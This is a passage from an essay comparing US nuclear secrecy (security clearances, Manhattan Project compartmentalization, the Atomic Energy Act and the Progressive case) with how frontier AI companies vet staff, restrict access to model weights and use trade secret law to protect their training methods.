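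Companies can reduce the conflict by limiting deep investigations to fewer people. Just Security recommends basing the depth of each employee's check on the damage that person could do. Most staff would need only a check of their legal status and a search of government watch lists. People who use unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities would also answer questions about their foreign contacts. The few who could copy model weights or switch off a model's safeguards would go through a procedure close to the government's, with a detailed questionnaire, the SEAD-4 guidelines and continuous checks.

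This works better for model weights than for training methods. Hundreds of researchers may know a company's methods. If the company puts them all in the top group, it has to investigate most of its research staff in depth. If it leaves them out, people it has barely checked will hold some of its most valuable secrets.

A recent criminal case shows how much any check at hiring can miss. In October 2026 federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, and charged him with hiding a recording device in a conference room. He has not been convicted. He had joined the company in 2025 (Forlini, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*). Court filings allege that he was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who was trying to recruit him for a new AI venture (AsiaOne, 2026, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security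 lapses for years, sources say*).

A review of foreign contacts might have found that relationship if the relationship had started before he was hired, but this is unclear from the public accounts. Monitoring inside the building led to his arrest. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the device on September 30 and put a camera in the room. The FBI says the camera then recorded him checking behind the television where the device had been. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed model weights or source code.

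Executives are a harder problem for a company's security staff. In November 2026 Jensen Huang lost his job as Nvidia's chief executive after he admitted to an affair with a woman whom US officials suspect of spying for China. Ma reports that Nvidia's board does not think the company's secrets were compromised, and China denies any espionage. Anyone with a Q clearance, whatever their rank, must report a close relationship with a foreign citizen, and officials outside the company decide what to do about it. At an AI company, the security staff ultimately work for the executives they might need to investigate. Huxiu reports that security staff cannot overrule executives.

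### The offer of federal help

In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that could help companies vet their staff. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced AI. These partnerships "may include" sharing intelligence on threats, running joint security exercises and "assisting with personnel vetting".

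Those few words are the whole provision on vetting. They don't specify which employees the government would check, what standard it would apply, or whether someone it advised against could appeal. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* points out that companies don't have to take part. Agencies don't have to offer vetting either, even to companies that are willing.

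Just Security describes a form of this help in which an agency would search its own files and send the company only a recommendation about access, so the sensitive information would stay with the government. This could ease the problem with California's law, since the company would have no detailed report to hand over. Congress could also override the state's procedures for a narrow set of sensitive AI jobs.

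An arrangement like this would make vetting stronger but less fair. The company would probably follow a negative recommendation without knowing the reason, and the employee might never learn about it. Oppenheimer at least knew the charges against him. If the government makes recommendations, it should also provide a way to contest them.

The deadline for forming the partnerships passed in early October 2026. As of early December, no agency or company appears to have announced any vetting under the memorandum, although agencies could be quietly helping with it. On September 29 the White House and six technology companies signed a separate voluntary accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes terms on model controls, audits and oversight by company boards, but none on staff checks.

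Government help may matter more in other areas than in vetting. *AI Security Priorities* lists vetting adapted to sensitive AI work among the areas where companies need to cooperate with government. But the experts it consulted did not include vetting in their top ten priorities, which include sharing threat information and protecting weights with special hardware.

### Which effects depend on a small community

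Clearance can protect secrets by keeping risky people out, by making those inside afraid of getting caught, and by threatening to end their careers. Each of these methods depends on the size of the community in a different way.

A large community can still keep risky people out. About four million people were eligible for some kind of US clearance in the late 2010s, according to reports by the Director of National Intelligence. That is many times the number who know secrets at frontier AI companies. Screening is also getting cheaper and faster. An official of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which runs most federal background investigations, said that AI was cutting some of this work from months to hours while people still made the decisions (DiMolfetta 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). Selection does require legal power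 to search records and punish lies, and a willingness to turn away many innocent people. A government could have both for AI, but a company has very little of that legal power.

Fear of getting caught depends partly on how many people know a particular secret. If a design known to six people turned up abroad, investigators could question all six, whereas each of two thousand researchers who knew a training method could reasonably expect to escape suspicion if it leaked. Even a large community can maintain this fear by limiting each secret to a small group or by logging who opens which files.

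Small groups may also build loyalty. Wellerstein told D'Agostino that the rituals of secrecy make people feel they belong to a select group. A team of fifty could have that feeling, but it would be difficult to give it to half a million AI developers. Wellerstein added that the same rituals can make people think they have more control than they do.

How much losing a clearance threatens a career depends on who controls the jobs. A bomb designer who loses a Q clearance can't design bombs for any other employer in the United States, because they all need the same government's permission. This would be true whether there were 500 designers or 50,000. Even in nuclear work, the threat was weaker for people with other options. After losing his clearance, Oppenheimer remained director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which didn't require one. Wellerstein, a historian, never applied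 for a clearance because he saw no point in learning things he couldn't share. His career didn't depend on having one.

Most AI researchers are closer to Wellerstein's position than to the bomb designer's. Huxiu reports that OpenAI dismissed three researchers after an investigation into leaks. The company could cut off their access to its own secrets, but it could not stop a competitor from hiring them.

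## Compartmentalization: limiting what each person knows

A person with a Q clearance may read secret US government information about nuclear weapons only if they need it for a particular job. Officials grant clearances to people they trust, then use compartmentalization to limit how much each of them learns. An engineer who designs detonators may have the same clearance as a chemist who processes plutonium, but neither has a right to see the other's documents.

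Compartmentalization limits the damage when vetting fails, even if nobody ever identifies the spy. This mattered a lot in the Manhattan Project, whose security force listened to phone calls and read mail but didn't catch a single spy at Los Alamos (Wellerstein 2015, *Why spy?*).

### How the Manhattan Project divided the work

Leslie Groves wanted everyone on the project to understand their own part of it thoroughly, "that, and nothing more". Isegoria's *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood* (2025) quotes this rule from his memoir. He also wanted to keep people on task, and demanded that scientists not pursue research that had no direct use for the bomb, according to Atomic Archive's *Oppenheimer and Groves*.

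Much of the Manhattan Project's compartmentalization came from keeping work on uranium, plutonium and bomb design at separate sites. In Live Science's *What was the Manhattan Project?*, Alex Wellerstein explains that the questions studied at the university laboratories could pass for some other application of physics, while anyone at Los Alamos was plainly working on a bomb. The Army therefore put that laboratory in the remote mountains of New Mexico. Nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014).

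Code names made overheard fragments less useful. Oak Ridge was Site X, Hanford Site W and Los Alamos Site Y. Scientists called plutonium "49", from the last digits of its atomic number, 94, and of the isotope they wanted, plutonium-239. The physicist Niels Bohr traveled as Nicholas Baker.

Badges showed guards how much a person was allowed to know. The museum reports that construction workers and junior engineers generally wore red or blue badges. Senior scientists wore white badges, which at Los Alamos let them attend lectures on the whole project's progress. Censors read all mail to and from Los Alamos and removed anything about the site's location or work. When the physicist Richard Feynman exchanged coded puzzles with his wife, security officials questioned him and asked him to stop.

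Plant operators could do their jobs without knowing what the plant was for. At one Oak Ridge uranium plant, Tennessee Eastman hired mostly young women from the area to watch meters and turn knobs whenever a needle drifted. Nobody told them they were separating uranium isotopes. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy, later described a production race that these operators won against a team of scientists with doctorates. He thought the scientists lost time trying to find out why the needles moved.

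But ignorance could also be dangerous. Feynman recalled that a Los Alamos colleague, Emilio Segrè, visited Oak Ridge and saw workers moving large containers of uranium in solution. Water slows neutrons, so a chain reaction can start in a solution with much less enriched uranium than a bomb needs. The workers did not know this, because the Army had not told them what the uranium was for. Feynman went to Oak Ridge, where the officers agreed to let him explain the danger, and the engineers then redesigned parts of the plant.

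### The colloquium at Los Alamos

Groves wanted the same divisions inside Los Alamos. Edward Condon, the laboratory's deputy director, resigned on April 26, 1943, weeks after it opened. Seidel's *Here's your damned organization chart* reports Condon's complaint that compartmentalization left Oppenheimer to do a very hard job "with three hands tied behind" his back. Condon worried mainly that Los Alamos could not coordinate with the other sites.

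In May the physicist Hans Bethe proposed a weekly technical colloquium for the laboratory's scientific staff, and the governing board put Edward Teller in charge of it. Groves called it a major security hazard because every scientist who attended could learn about problems far outside their own work. Oppenheimer wanted it for scientific reasons, having seen at Berkeley what collaboration could do. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History describes the colloquia as a way to bring people from every discipline together on the hardest problems. But Oppenheimer argued to Groves that people who understood the project would better understand why they had to keep it secret.

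Groves gave in for the sake of morale and unity, but according to Seidel, he forbade any discussion of work at other laboratories or of production schedules. So Oppenheimer won the argument about his own laboratory, but Condon's objection about the other sites went unanswered. The danger at Oak Ridge shows that the objection was reasonable.

It is hard to say how much the colloquium helped spies. Two of them, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, were on the scientific staff. But Fuchs worked on the theory of implosion, the method of setting off the plutonium bomb by squeezing its core with explosives, so he would have known much of what he gave away even without attending. David Greenglass, an Army machinist who also spied, had no access to the meetings and passed on rough sketches of the parts his shop made. His information was much cruder than Fuchs's, partly because he knew less and partly because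 he had less training in physics.

The gain in speed from sharing information is just as hard to measure. In 1944 Segrè's group found that reactor-made plutonium would not work in the gun-type bomb the laboratory had planned for it. Oppenheimer reorganized most of Los Alamos around implosion that August, and his staff tested an implosion bomb the following July. That work needed theorists, explosives experts and metallurgists, and it probably helped that many of them already knew about each other's problems.

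Groves could let some scientists talk freely to each other because this exception covered a small portion of the project. Goldberg (1995) writes in *Groves and the Scientists* that Groves understood the scientists' work was only one of many critical components. The plants and suppliers stayed compartmentalized. The scientists who could talk freely also lived behind a fence, with guards at the gate and censors reading their letters.

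### Why division helps

Suppose a secret has three equally important parts, and 150 people work on it. If all 150 know all three parts, one disloyal person can give away the whole secret. If they are split into three groups of 50, each knowing a different part, that person can give away only a third.

A spy agency that wants the whole secret then needs someone in each of the three groups. If three of the 150 people are disloyal and nobody knew this when assigning them to groups, the division lowers the chance of losing the whole secret from 100 percent to about 23 percent. Of the 551,300 possible sets of three people, 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000 include one person from each group.

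| Disloyal people among the 150 | Average share of the secret lost | Chance of losing the whole secret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0% |
| 2 | 56% | 0% |
| 3 | 71% | 23% |
| 10 | 99% | 96% |

Dividing people into groups helps most when disloyal people are rare. In this example, it barely helps if ten people are disloyal, although more and smaller groups would work better.

The calculation overstates how well compartmentalization protects a secret. Somebody has to fit the three parts together, and if five managers know all of them, one disloyal manager can give away everything. An employee who has moved through all three groups also knows all three parts. A competent rival may be able to work out the rest from only one part. Groves worried about this too. In a passage in Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source* (2025), he describes combining published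 scraps as a main source of knowledge for every intelligence organization.

### Dividing knowledge inside an AI company

AI companies grew out of a research culture in which colleagues shared almost everything. In 2024, Situational Awareness estimated that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets at the leading companies, with almost no internal barriers. Leopold Aschenbrenner thought the number could be much smaller. He guessed that only dozens of people at a company need the details of how to implement a given breakthrough, though more need the general idea. He cited trading firms like Jane Street as evidence that private firms can keep such secrets, even though an employee could ruin the firm's advantage by talking to a competitor for an hour.

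Brass-Gershovich and colleagues show how compartmentalization would work in practice through an imaginary researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data. Another team at her company has found a cheaper way to train models, and she needs to know how the savings depend on the data.

If an AI company doesn't restrict who can see its research, an employee can ask a colleague about a method on Slack, and he can paste all of it into a channel that dozens of employees can read. She can then download it to her laptop. Anyone who breaks into the account of someone in that channel can steal a method worth hundreds of millions of dollars in computing.

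If the company shares research only with people who need it, she asks her manager, and the other team's leader sends a summary of how the savings vary with the data, but she never sees the method. A stricter company gives each project a code name and a list of authorized staff, and logs the summary when it passes between projects. Under the strictest arrangement, she doesn't know who works on the other project. Two researchers on that project write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it between buildings on a storage device.

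Somebody else can write a short answer to Dr. Chen's question for her, but much research doesn't work that way. A researcher investigating why a training run failed may need to look through the code, data and records of hundreds of earlier experiments without knowing beforehand which one matters. A shared code repository makes this easy, but it also lets one disloyal employee copy nearly everything. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, which makes it particularly hard to confine each person to one. The 20 experts in their study strongly agreed that compartmentalization was necessary but disagreed about whether the most disruptive measures were worth the lost productivity.

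AI companies have restricted some projects to named staff. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI used a system called "tenting" while developing its o1 model, code-named Strawberry. Employees had to check that a colleague was in the Strawberry tent before discussing the project in shared parts of the office. This resembles the Manhattan Project's rule, but OpenAI did not control its staff's mail or travel, and someone in the tent could still have dinner with friends from a rival company. Los Alamos combined open discussion inside with tight control of outside contact, while AI companies have mostly had only the open discussion.

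AI systems can also carry information across these barriers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to the whole code base may show engineers material from projects they have no permission to see. To prevent this, a company would have to give each project its own assistant or restrict the assistant to material its user has permission to see.

Limiting what employees know could slow a company's research and also make its models less safe. The workers at Oak Ridge couldn't recognize a danger that nobody had explained to them. Similarly, a safety researcher who can't find out how a model was trained may not know what to test it for. Companies that divide their research should therefore give some safety staff access to all of it, even though this makes each of those people a larger security risk.

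### Cutting access to model weights

RAND (2024) recommended that AI companies sharply reduce how many people can access their model weights. Sella Nevo, who led the study, explained why in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*). Even if a company were 98 percent sure of each of 50 employees, he said, giving them all full access would leave an almost two-thirds chance of a leak.

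Since most work at an AI company needs no direct access to the full weights, RAND suggested that even authorized staff should reach them only in ways that make copying difficult, and it gave example limits on how many people could use each:

| Kind of access | Example limit |
|---|---|
| Running any code on the weights, with a cap on how much data comes out | 100 people |
| Working with the weights directly, on an isolated network that no storage device may enter or leave | 50 people |
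| Making copies of the weights | 20 people |

The cap on output works because the files are so large. In one of RAND's examples, each researcher can take out one gigabyte a month. At that rate, one thief would need more than 80 years to copy a one-terabyte model, and fifty thieves together would need 20 months. RAND warns that a compressed or partial copy might still be useful, and advises companies to assume that the part worth stealing is at most a tenth of the full size. Fifty thieves could copy that much in two months, so a company also has to limit the number of accounts. RAND also gives a much stricter example, in which less than 1 percent of the weights could leave in a year through all accounts combined.

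The 32 experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should be authorized to access the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless that number falls to the low tens. Others thought such a reduction unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. A company that adopts RAND's restricted forms of access can stop most people from copying the weights while still letting them use the model, which makes the stricter position easier to accept.

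The measures companies report are less specific than this advice. OpenAI said in an October 2023 post, quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, that it did not distribute unreleased weights outside the company and its partner Microsoft. That limits which organizations have the weights but not how many people do. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that access to the weights of its most capable models required approval from two people, and that it was limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold them. However, its security standard for those models did not cover threats from sophisticated insiders, meaning staff who already had access to such systems or could request it. No company appears to have publicly adopted caps like RAND's.

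Special hardware could eventually help with this. With confidential computing, a processor keeps the weights encrypted in memory while the model runs, so that even the machine's administrators can't read them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that this was the right next step, though it was not yet ready for everyday use. It still needed work in 2026, when *AI Security Priorities* ranked it fourth in importance and a tamper-resistant device for holding weights eighth. None of the paper's top ten priorities is specifically about limiting which researchers know a method.

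### Why methods are harder to divide

A company can let hundreds of people use its weights while hardly anyone can copy them, because people can work through software that doesn't give them the file. It can't protect an algorithmic secret this way, because researchers have to know a method to work on it.

Size makes the difference greater. Copying weights means moving a very large file, which a company can slow down or notice. RAND observes that a model's architecture, the structure that developers choose before training, is small enough for an engineer to memorize and take out of the company, and that many more people need to know it than need access to the weights. A recorder hidden in a conference room could pick up a training method but not a set of weights.

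A company can also take back access to weights by closing an account, but it can't make a researcher forget a method.

Some methods are easier to divide than others. A training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is hard to memorize, so a company can split it among teams and protect the files much as it protects weights. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable a method is and how hard it is to steal. Their example is the attention mechanism behind the transformer, the design modern language models rely on. It was one of the field's most important ideas, but someone could have leaked it in a conversation at a party.

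Compartmentalization can therefore make a large workforce resemble a small one, as it did on the Manhattan Project. AI companies can get a similar effect for weights and large pieces of engineering. For a short, valuable idea, they can at most tell fewer people, and each company can do this only for its own staff.

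## Legal duties to keep silent

Researchers still remember a training method after they resign, so AI companies rely on rules to stop them from disclosing it, as the government does with nuclear scientists.

A rule of silence is enforceable if it meets six conditions:

1. A law or contract defines the secret clearly enough for people to recognize it.
2. The rule places a duty on the person who knows the secret.
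3. Somebody detects the disclosure.
4. Investigators can attribute it to a particular person and prove it.
5. A court has jurisdiction over that person.
6. The penalty is severe enough to deter people.

Moderate weaknesses in several conditions can together make a rule ineffective. Suppose investigators have a 50 percent chance of succeeding at each of three steps: noticing a leak, identifying the leaker, and getting that person into court. The leaker then faces punishment one time in eight. To someone who multiplies the sentence by the probability of punishment, a ten-year prison term is no worse than fifteen months served for certain.

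### Information that is secret from its creation

Most US government secrets are secret because an official classified them. The executive order that lets officials do this covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. Officials therefore can't use it to classify a private researcher's discovery, however dangerous it is.

The Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data by subject instead. The category includes all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, on producing special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on using that material to generate energy. The only exception is data the government has declassified. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) explains that information fitting this definition is "born secret", even if an academic discovers it without government involvement.

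Congress first defined Restricted Data in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. In 1954 it added weapon design to the definition and gave companies access to some of the data so they could develop nuclear power. It also relaxed the test for declassification, which now allows data to be released if that would not create an undue risk.

The Act's main criminal provision applies to anyone who has Restricted Data, no matter how they got it. Under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, a person who discloses it to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for life. Congress removed the death penalty in 1969. Someone who didn't intend harm but had reason to believe the disclosure would cause it faces up to ten years in prison and a $50,000 fine.

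The U.S. Code's *Disclosure of Restricted Data* also prohibits current and former government employees, contractors and licensees from knowingly giving Restricted Data to an unauthorized person, even if they had no reason to expect harm. The maximum penalty is a $12,500 fine, which most people in nuclear weapons work would find less serious than losing their clearance.

Prosecutors seldom use these laws. Mark and Scher explain that a trial can force the government to confirm or reveal more secrets, so agencies often prefer to discipline leakers quietly. Even when a leak includes Restricted Data, prosecutors often bring charges under the Espionage Act instead. They must also bring charges for the main offenses within ten years. The Atomic Energy Act therefore defines the secret and the duty to keep it unusually well, but is much less useful for catching and convicting people who break it.

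### Secrets discovered by private companies

The US government has very rarely told private inventors that their own discoveries were secret. In the best-known case, in 2001, it classified parts of SILEX, an Australian company's process for enriching uranium with lasers. The Federation of American Scientists first reported that this was the only such case, then corrected itself. The director of the Energy Department's classification office remembered another laser process, and his predecessor remembered laser fusion work at the company KMS Fusion in the early 1970s.

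In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission published a notice telling "any person" working on ways to separate isotopes to contact the Commission once they had demonstrated a process, so that it could tell them what was classified. The Commission thus relied on researchers to come forward. This was probably workable because few people were separating isotopes, and those who were had good reason to keep good relations with the Commission.

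In a review of Alex Wellerstein's book on nuclear secrecy, the Federation of American Scientists calls the power to classify private work "constitutionally questionable". No court appears to have ruled on that power in any of the three laser cases. The closest test involved a magazine article, and the government argued that the information in it was already classified.

### The *Progressive* case

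In February 1979, Howard Morland, a freelance writer without a clearance, finished an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, planned to publish it to show that nuclear secrecy was futile and prevented informed public debate. On February 27, the managing editor sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details.

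Department officials decided that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data. They offered to help rewrite those passages so that the rest could appear. The magazine replied that it would publish unless a court stopped it. The government sued on March 8 and got a temporary restraining order the next day. On March 26 Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction.

The magazine argued that anyone diligent could find the same information in public sources. Hans Bethe, the Los Alamos physicist, told the court that the article described design concepts missing from the public literature. Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, agreed with Bethe and held that the Atomic Energy Act's ban on communicating Restricted Data applied to the writer and the magazine, and that publishing an article counts as communicating.

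Warren thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get the hydrogen bomb sooner. He did not think it would let anyone build one in a basement, since that takes a large industry and many skilled people. To show how much time a short explanation can save, he gave the example of French physicists in the late 1930s who left a basic feature of chain reactions out of an equation. Nobody in the field noticed the omission for about a year. Warren thought it was worth delaying other countries even if they would eventually build the bomb anyway.

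Warren also had to distinguish the case from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. He pointed out that the history described events at least three years old and that the government had shown little risk beyond embarrassment. Most importantly, no specific statute had prohibited publishing the history, whereas the Atomic Energy Act prohibited disclosing Restricted Data.

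Warren then compared the consequences of a mistake in either direction. Wrongly stopping the magazine would seriously damage press freedom, but a later court or legislature could repair that, whereas wrongly letting it publish might contribute to a nuclear war. This argument is persuasive for hydrogen bombs but risky as a general rule, because a government could use it to suppress almost anything by describing a terrible enough outcome, even a very unlikely one. Warren limited this danger somewhat by also finding that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

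The injunction lasted about six months. While the magazine was appealing, another Madison newspaper, the *Press Connection*, which the injunction did not cover, published a letter containing much of the same information from Chuck Hansen, an amateur weapons researcher. The government then dropped the case. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on October 1 (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979). Morland's article appeared in November, according to MTSU's encyclopedia entry *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The government did not prosecute anyone.

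The Act says that people without clearances must keep Restricted Data secret, and one trial judge agreed. His decision does not bind other courts, and the Supreme Court has never considered the question. The case also showed that a court can stop a publisher who announces a plan in advance but can do little about somebody who publishes first.

### What binds an AI researcher

Most people at frontier AI companies must keep their employers' secrets because they signed confidentiality agreements. These contracts bind only the people who sign them. If an engineer tells a journalist about a training method, the company can sue the engineer for breach of contract, but it has no such claim against the journalist, who signed no agreement.

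Trade secret law applies to some outsiders. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, an owner can sue anyone who acquires a secret by improper means. The owner can also sue anyone who uses or discloses the secret and knows, or has reason to know, that someone obtained it improperly or broke a duty to protect it. Anyone may still discover the secret independently or by taking a product apart.

A trade secret, like Restricted Data, can exist without an official designating it. The law firm Steptoe's *Trade secret litigation shows no signs of slowing* notes that companies can create these secrets instantly and lose them just as fast. If a leaked training method becomes widely known, the leaker is still liable, but other companies can generally use it. The government is much stricter about Restricted Data, and told Warren that information could still be restricted after somebody had published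 it.

A trade secret can also lose its value without leaking. *What happens to a trade secret when technology moves on?* (Brown, 2026) discusses a Texas lawsuit between two companies that developed self-driving trucks. The plaintiff had left the American trucking business, and its former chief executive had founded the defendant. The plaintiff's claimed secrets included methods of labeling road data, which may be much less useful to a company that trains its trucks with a newer kind of machine learning. Obsolescence limits the damage an old leak can do, but it also means that a company must act before the secret becomes worthless.

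The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes some trade secret theft a crime, with a maximum prison sentence of ten years for commercial theft and fifteen for theft meant to benefit a foreign government. Stealing AI secrets therefore already carries serious criminal penalties. The fifteen-year maximum exceeds the ten years that the Atomic Energy Act sets for people who had reason to expect harm but didn't intend it.

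However, the commercial offense requires intent to economically benefit someone other than the owner, so a researcher who posts a method online in protest might not have committed it. If the same person posted a bomb design, prosecutors would need to prove only that there was reason to believe it would injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage.

### Proving that a rival used a secret

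Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025. It alleged that former xAI employees had taken confidential information to OpenAI, including source code for the Grok chatbot. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 but let xAI try again. On June 15 she dismissed it for good.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports that xAI had failed to show either that OpenAI had induced an engineer, Xuechen Li, to misuse secrets or that Li had revealed any in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Stanciuc's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* (2026) reports that the judge found xAI had at most described passive receipt of information, which the Defend Trade Secrets Act does not prohibit. In July xAI said it would appeal, and OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay more than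 $1 million of OpenAI's legal costs.

The case shows that it is much harder for a company to trace a leak than to notice that an employee has left. xAI knew that engineers had left and where they had gone, but not what they had said there. It needed plausible allegations about that before the court would let it demand OpenAI's internal records. Even if a rival starts using the same method, its own researchers may have discovered it. This problem would exist with only a few people who knew the method, but it gets worse when hundreds know it and many of them change jobs.

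Companies still sue despite the risk of losing. Apple sued OpenAI for trade secret theft four days before OpenAI sought its legal costs from xAI. Apple later alleged that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information after moving to OpenAI, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that attorneys attribute the growing use of such suits to competition for AI engineers and the weakness of other intellectual property protection for AI.

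LexisNexis' *Tracking trends in trade secret litigation* reports that claimants filed more than 1,500 trade secret suits in federal courts in 2025, the most ever. In California, home to most frontier AI companies, the number rose from 120 to 208 in one year, according to Daily Journal's *Boom times for trade secret cases and antitrust settlements* (2026). These figures cover every industry, so they don't show how many cases concern AI. The increase could mean that employees are taking more secrets, that companies are quicker to sue, or both.

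ABA Journal's *Record number of trade secret case filed in 2025, new report says* reports that trade secret cases are settling less often and taking longer to resolve. An AI company may therefore win damages only after the method it wanted to protect has become obsolete.

### The owner may decide not to keep the secret

The director of Los Alamos can't publish a bomb design to attract better physicists, because only the government can declassify Restricted Data. An AI company can publish its methods whenever it likes, and doing so can help it recruit researchers or win customers. Companies such as Meta and DeepSeek have described many of their methods in detail. Trade secret law protects the owner's commercial interest, so it doesn't help an employee or a government official who thinks publication would be dangerous.

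A company can also decide not to sue a leaker, because a lawsuit may require it to explain the secret to its rival's lawyers and turn over embarrassing records about its own hiring. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges without the company's permission, but they usually need its help to prove what the secret was and how the company protected it.

Export controls are one of the few tools that let the government overrule an owner. They restrict sending certain technology abroad or sharing it with foreign nationals inside the United States. But they exempt fundamental research, meaning research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely. Researchers lose the exemption if they accept limits on publication for commercial or security reasons. The controls also generally don't apply to already published technology.

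The exemption follows a policy that President Reagan set in 1985 for federally funded research. Under this policy, the government should classify such research if national security requires controlling it, and otherwise leave it unrestricted as far as possible. The policy makes sense because scientists find errors in each other's published work, and a university could hardly teach or recruit if ordinary seminars required licenses.

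For AI, however, the exemption depends on whether researchers intend to publish, whatever others could do with the result. A university group that found a much cheaper way to train powerful models could put it online, but a company that kept the same method secret might need a license to share it with a foreign engineer. Mark and Scher point out that the Atomic Energy Act, by contrast, applies to academics too.

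The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government silence private inventors, but only if they apply for a patent. A company that wants to hide a training method would have no reason to apply.

### Whether the government could classify AI research

An agency could not classify private AI research on its own authority. Under the major questions doctrine, courts require clear permission from Congress before an agency regulates something of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher find no existing law that gives such permission. The Defense Production Act, which a previous administration used to demand information from AI companies, is mainly for securing supplies.

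A federal statute would then have to survive the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Mark and Scher think the amendment probably protects algorithms but not model weights. People write training algorithms in readable code, discuss them with colleagues and learn them in graduate courses. Nobody communicates ideas by exchanging trillions of numerical weights, which work more like instructions to a machine.

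Mark and Scher's main precedent is *Bernstein v. Department of State*, in which Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a license to publish his encryption program. In the 1990s, the courts treated his source code as speech because cryptographers used it to exchange ideas. The decision is not binding, and the Supreme Court has never settled whether software is speech. If Mark and Scher are right, the Constitution gives the most protection to the secrets that AI companies find hardest to control, such as short descriptions of methods, which leak easily because one person can explain them to another.

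An order that forbids publication in advance is a prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. To justify one, the government must show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Classification alone does not meet this standard. The government lost the Pentagon Papers case even though the Vietnam history at issue was classified.

Opponents of AI classification have a strong argument that the danger is more speculative than it was in Warren's courtroom, where everyone knew what a hydrogen bomb could do. Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI, and that the courts had set no clear precedent for suppressing research because of a speculative danger, even an existential one. A training method also does no harm until somebody obtains the computing power, builds the model, and then misuses it or loses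 control of it. University researchers would have a particularly good case, because courts have long protected academic freedom and might protect a company's research less.

Supporters can reply that Morland's article would not have led directly to harm either. A country that read it would still have needed a weapons industry, and Warren accepted that helping such a country develop a bomb faster was enough to justify blocking publication. Supporters can also cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government stop a group from teaching conflict resolution to organizations designated as terrorist. The government did not have to prove that those organizations were about to attack the United States.

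*Holder* helps less than it first appears to. Mark and Scher use it to defend a different policy, requiring developers to get a license before releasing a model, which would face an easier legal test than a ban on publishing research. They think courts would find AI-assisted biological weapons a more convincing danger than loss of control over AI.

A law that classified frontier AI research in general would probably fail, at least for people outside the companies. A narrow law would have a better chance if the government had test results showing, for example, that a particular method enabled models to help make biological weapons. But the government may not have that evidence until researchers have already shared the method.

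The constitutional obstacle is much smaller for people who agree to keep silent. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writing for review. It let the government take his profits from a book, even though the government did not claim the book contained classified information. If researchers at AI companies accepted clearances and signed similar agreements, the government could probably enforce them. The First Amendment would mainly protect people who had never signed, such as professors, journalists, and researchers who found the same method independently.

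### Which conditions depend on the number of people

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | AI training methods | Main cause of the weakness in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Congress listed the subjects | Each company decides what to keep secret | No statute |
| Duty | Anyone who has the data | Employees, and outsiders who know or should know of a breach | No statute |
| Detection | Often years late | Difficult, since rivals hide their own methods | Many holders and employers |
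| Attribution | Easier when few people know the secret | Difficult when hundreds know it or a rival may have discovered it | Many holders and employers |
| Jurisdiction | US courts, for people they can reach | US courts, for people they can reach | Research takes place in many countries |
| Penalty | Up to life in prison | Up to 15 years in prison, or damages | The owner may not want to pursue the case |

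Congress could fix the definition and the duty without removing anyone from the AI workforce. The Atomic Energy Act already applies to everyone in the United States, nearly all of whom know no nuclear secrets. A similar AI law could also deal with the owner's reluctance to act by forbidding a company to publish and letting prosecutors charge leakers who had no economic motive.

A new US law would not make leaks much easier to detect or attribute, because it would not shorten the list of suspects. It also could not stop a researcher in Beijing who independently discovers the method from disclosing it.

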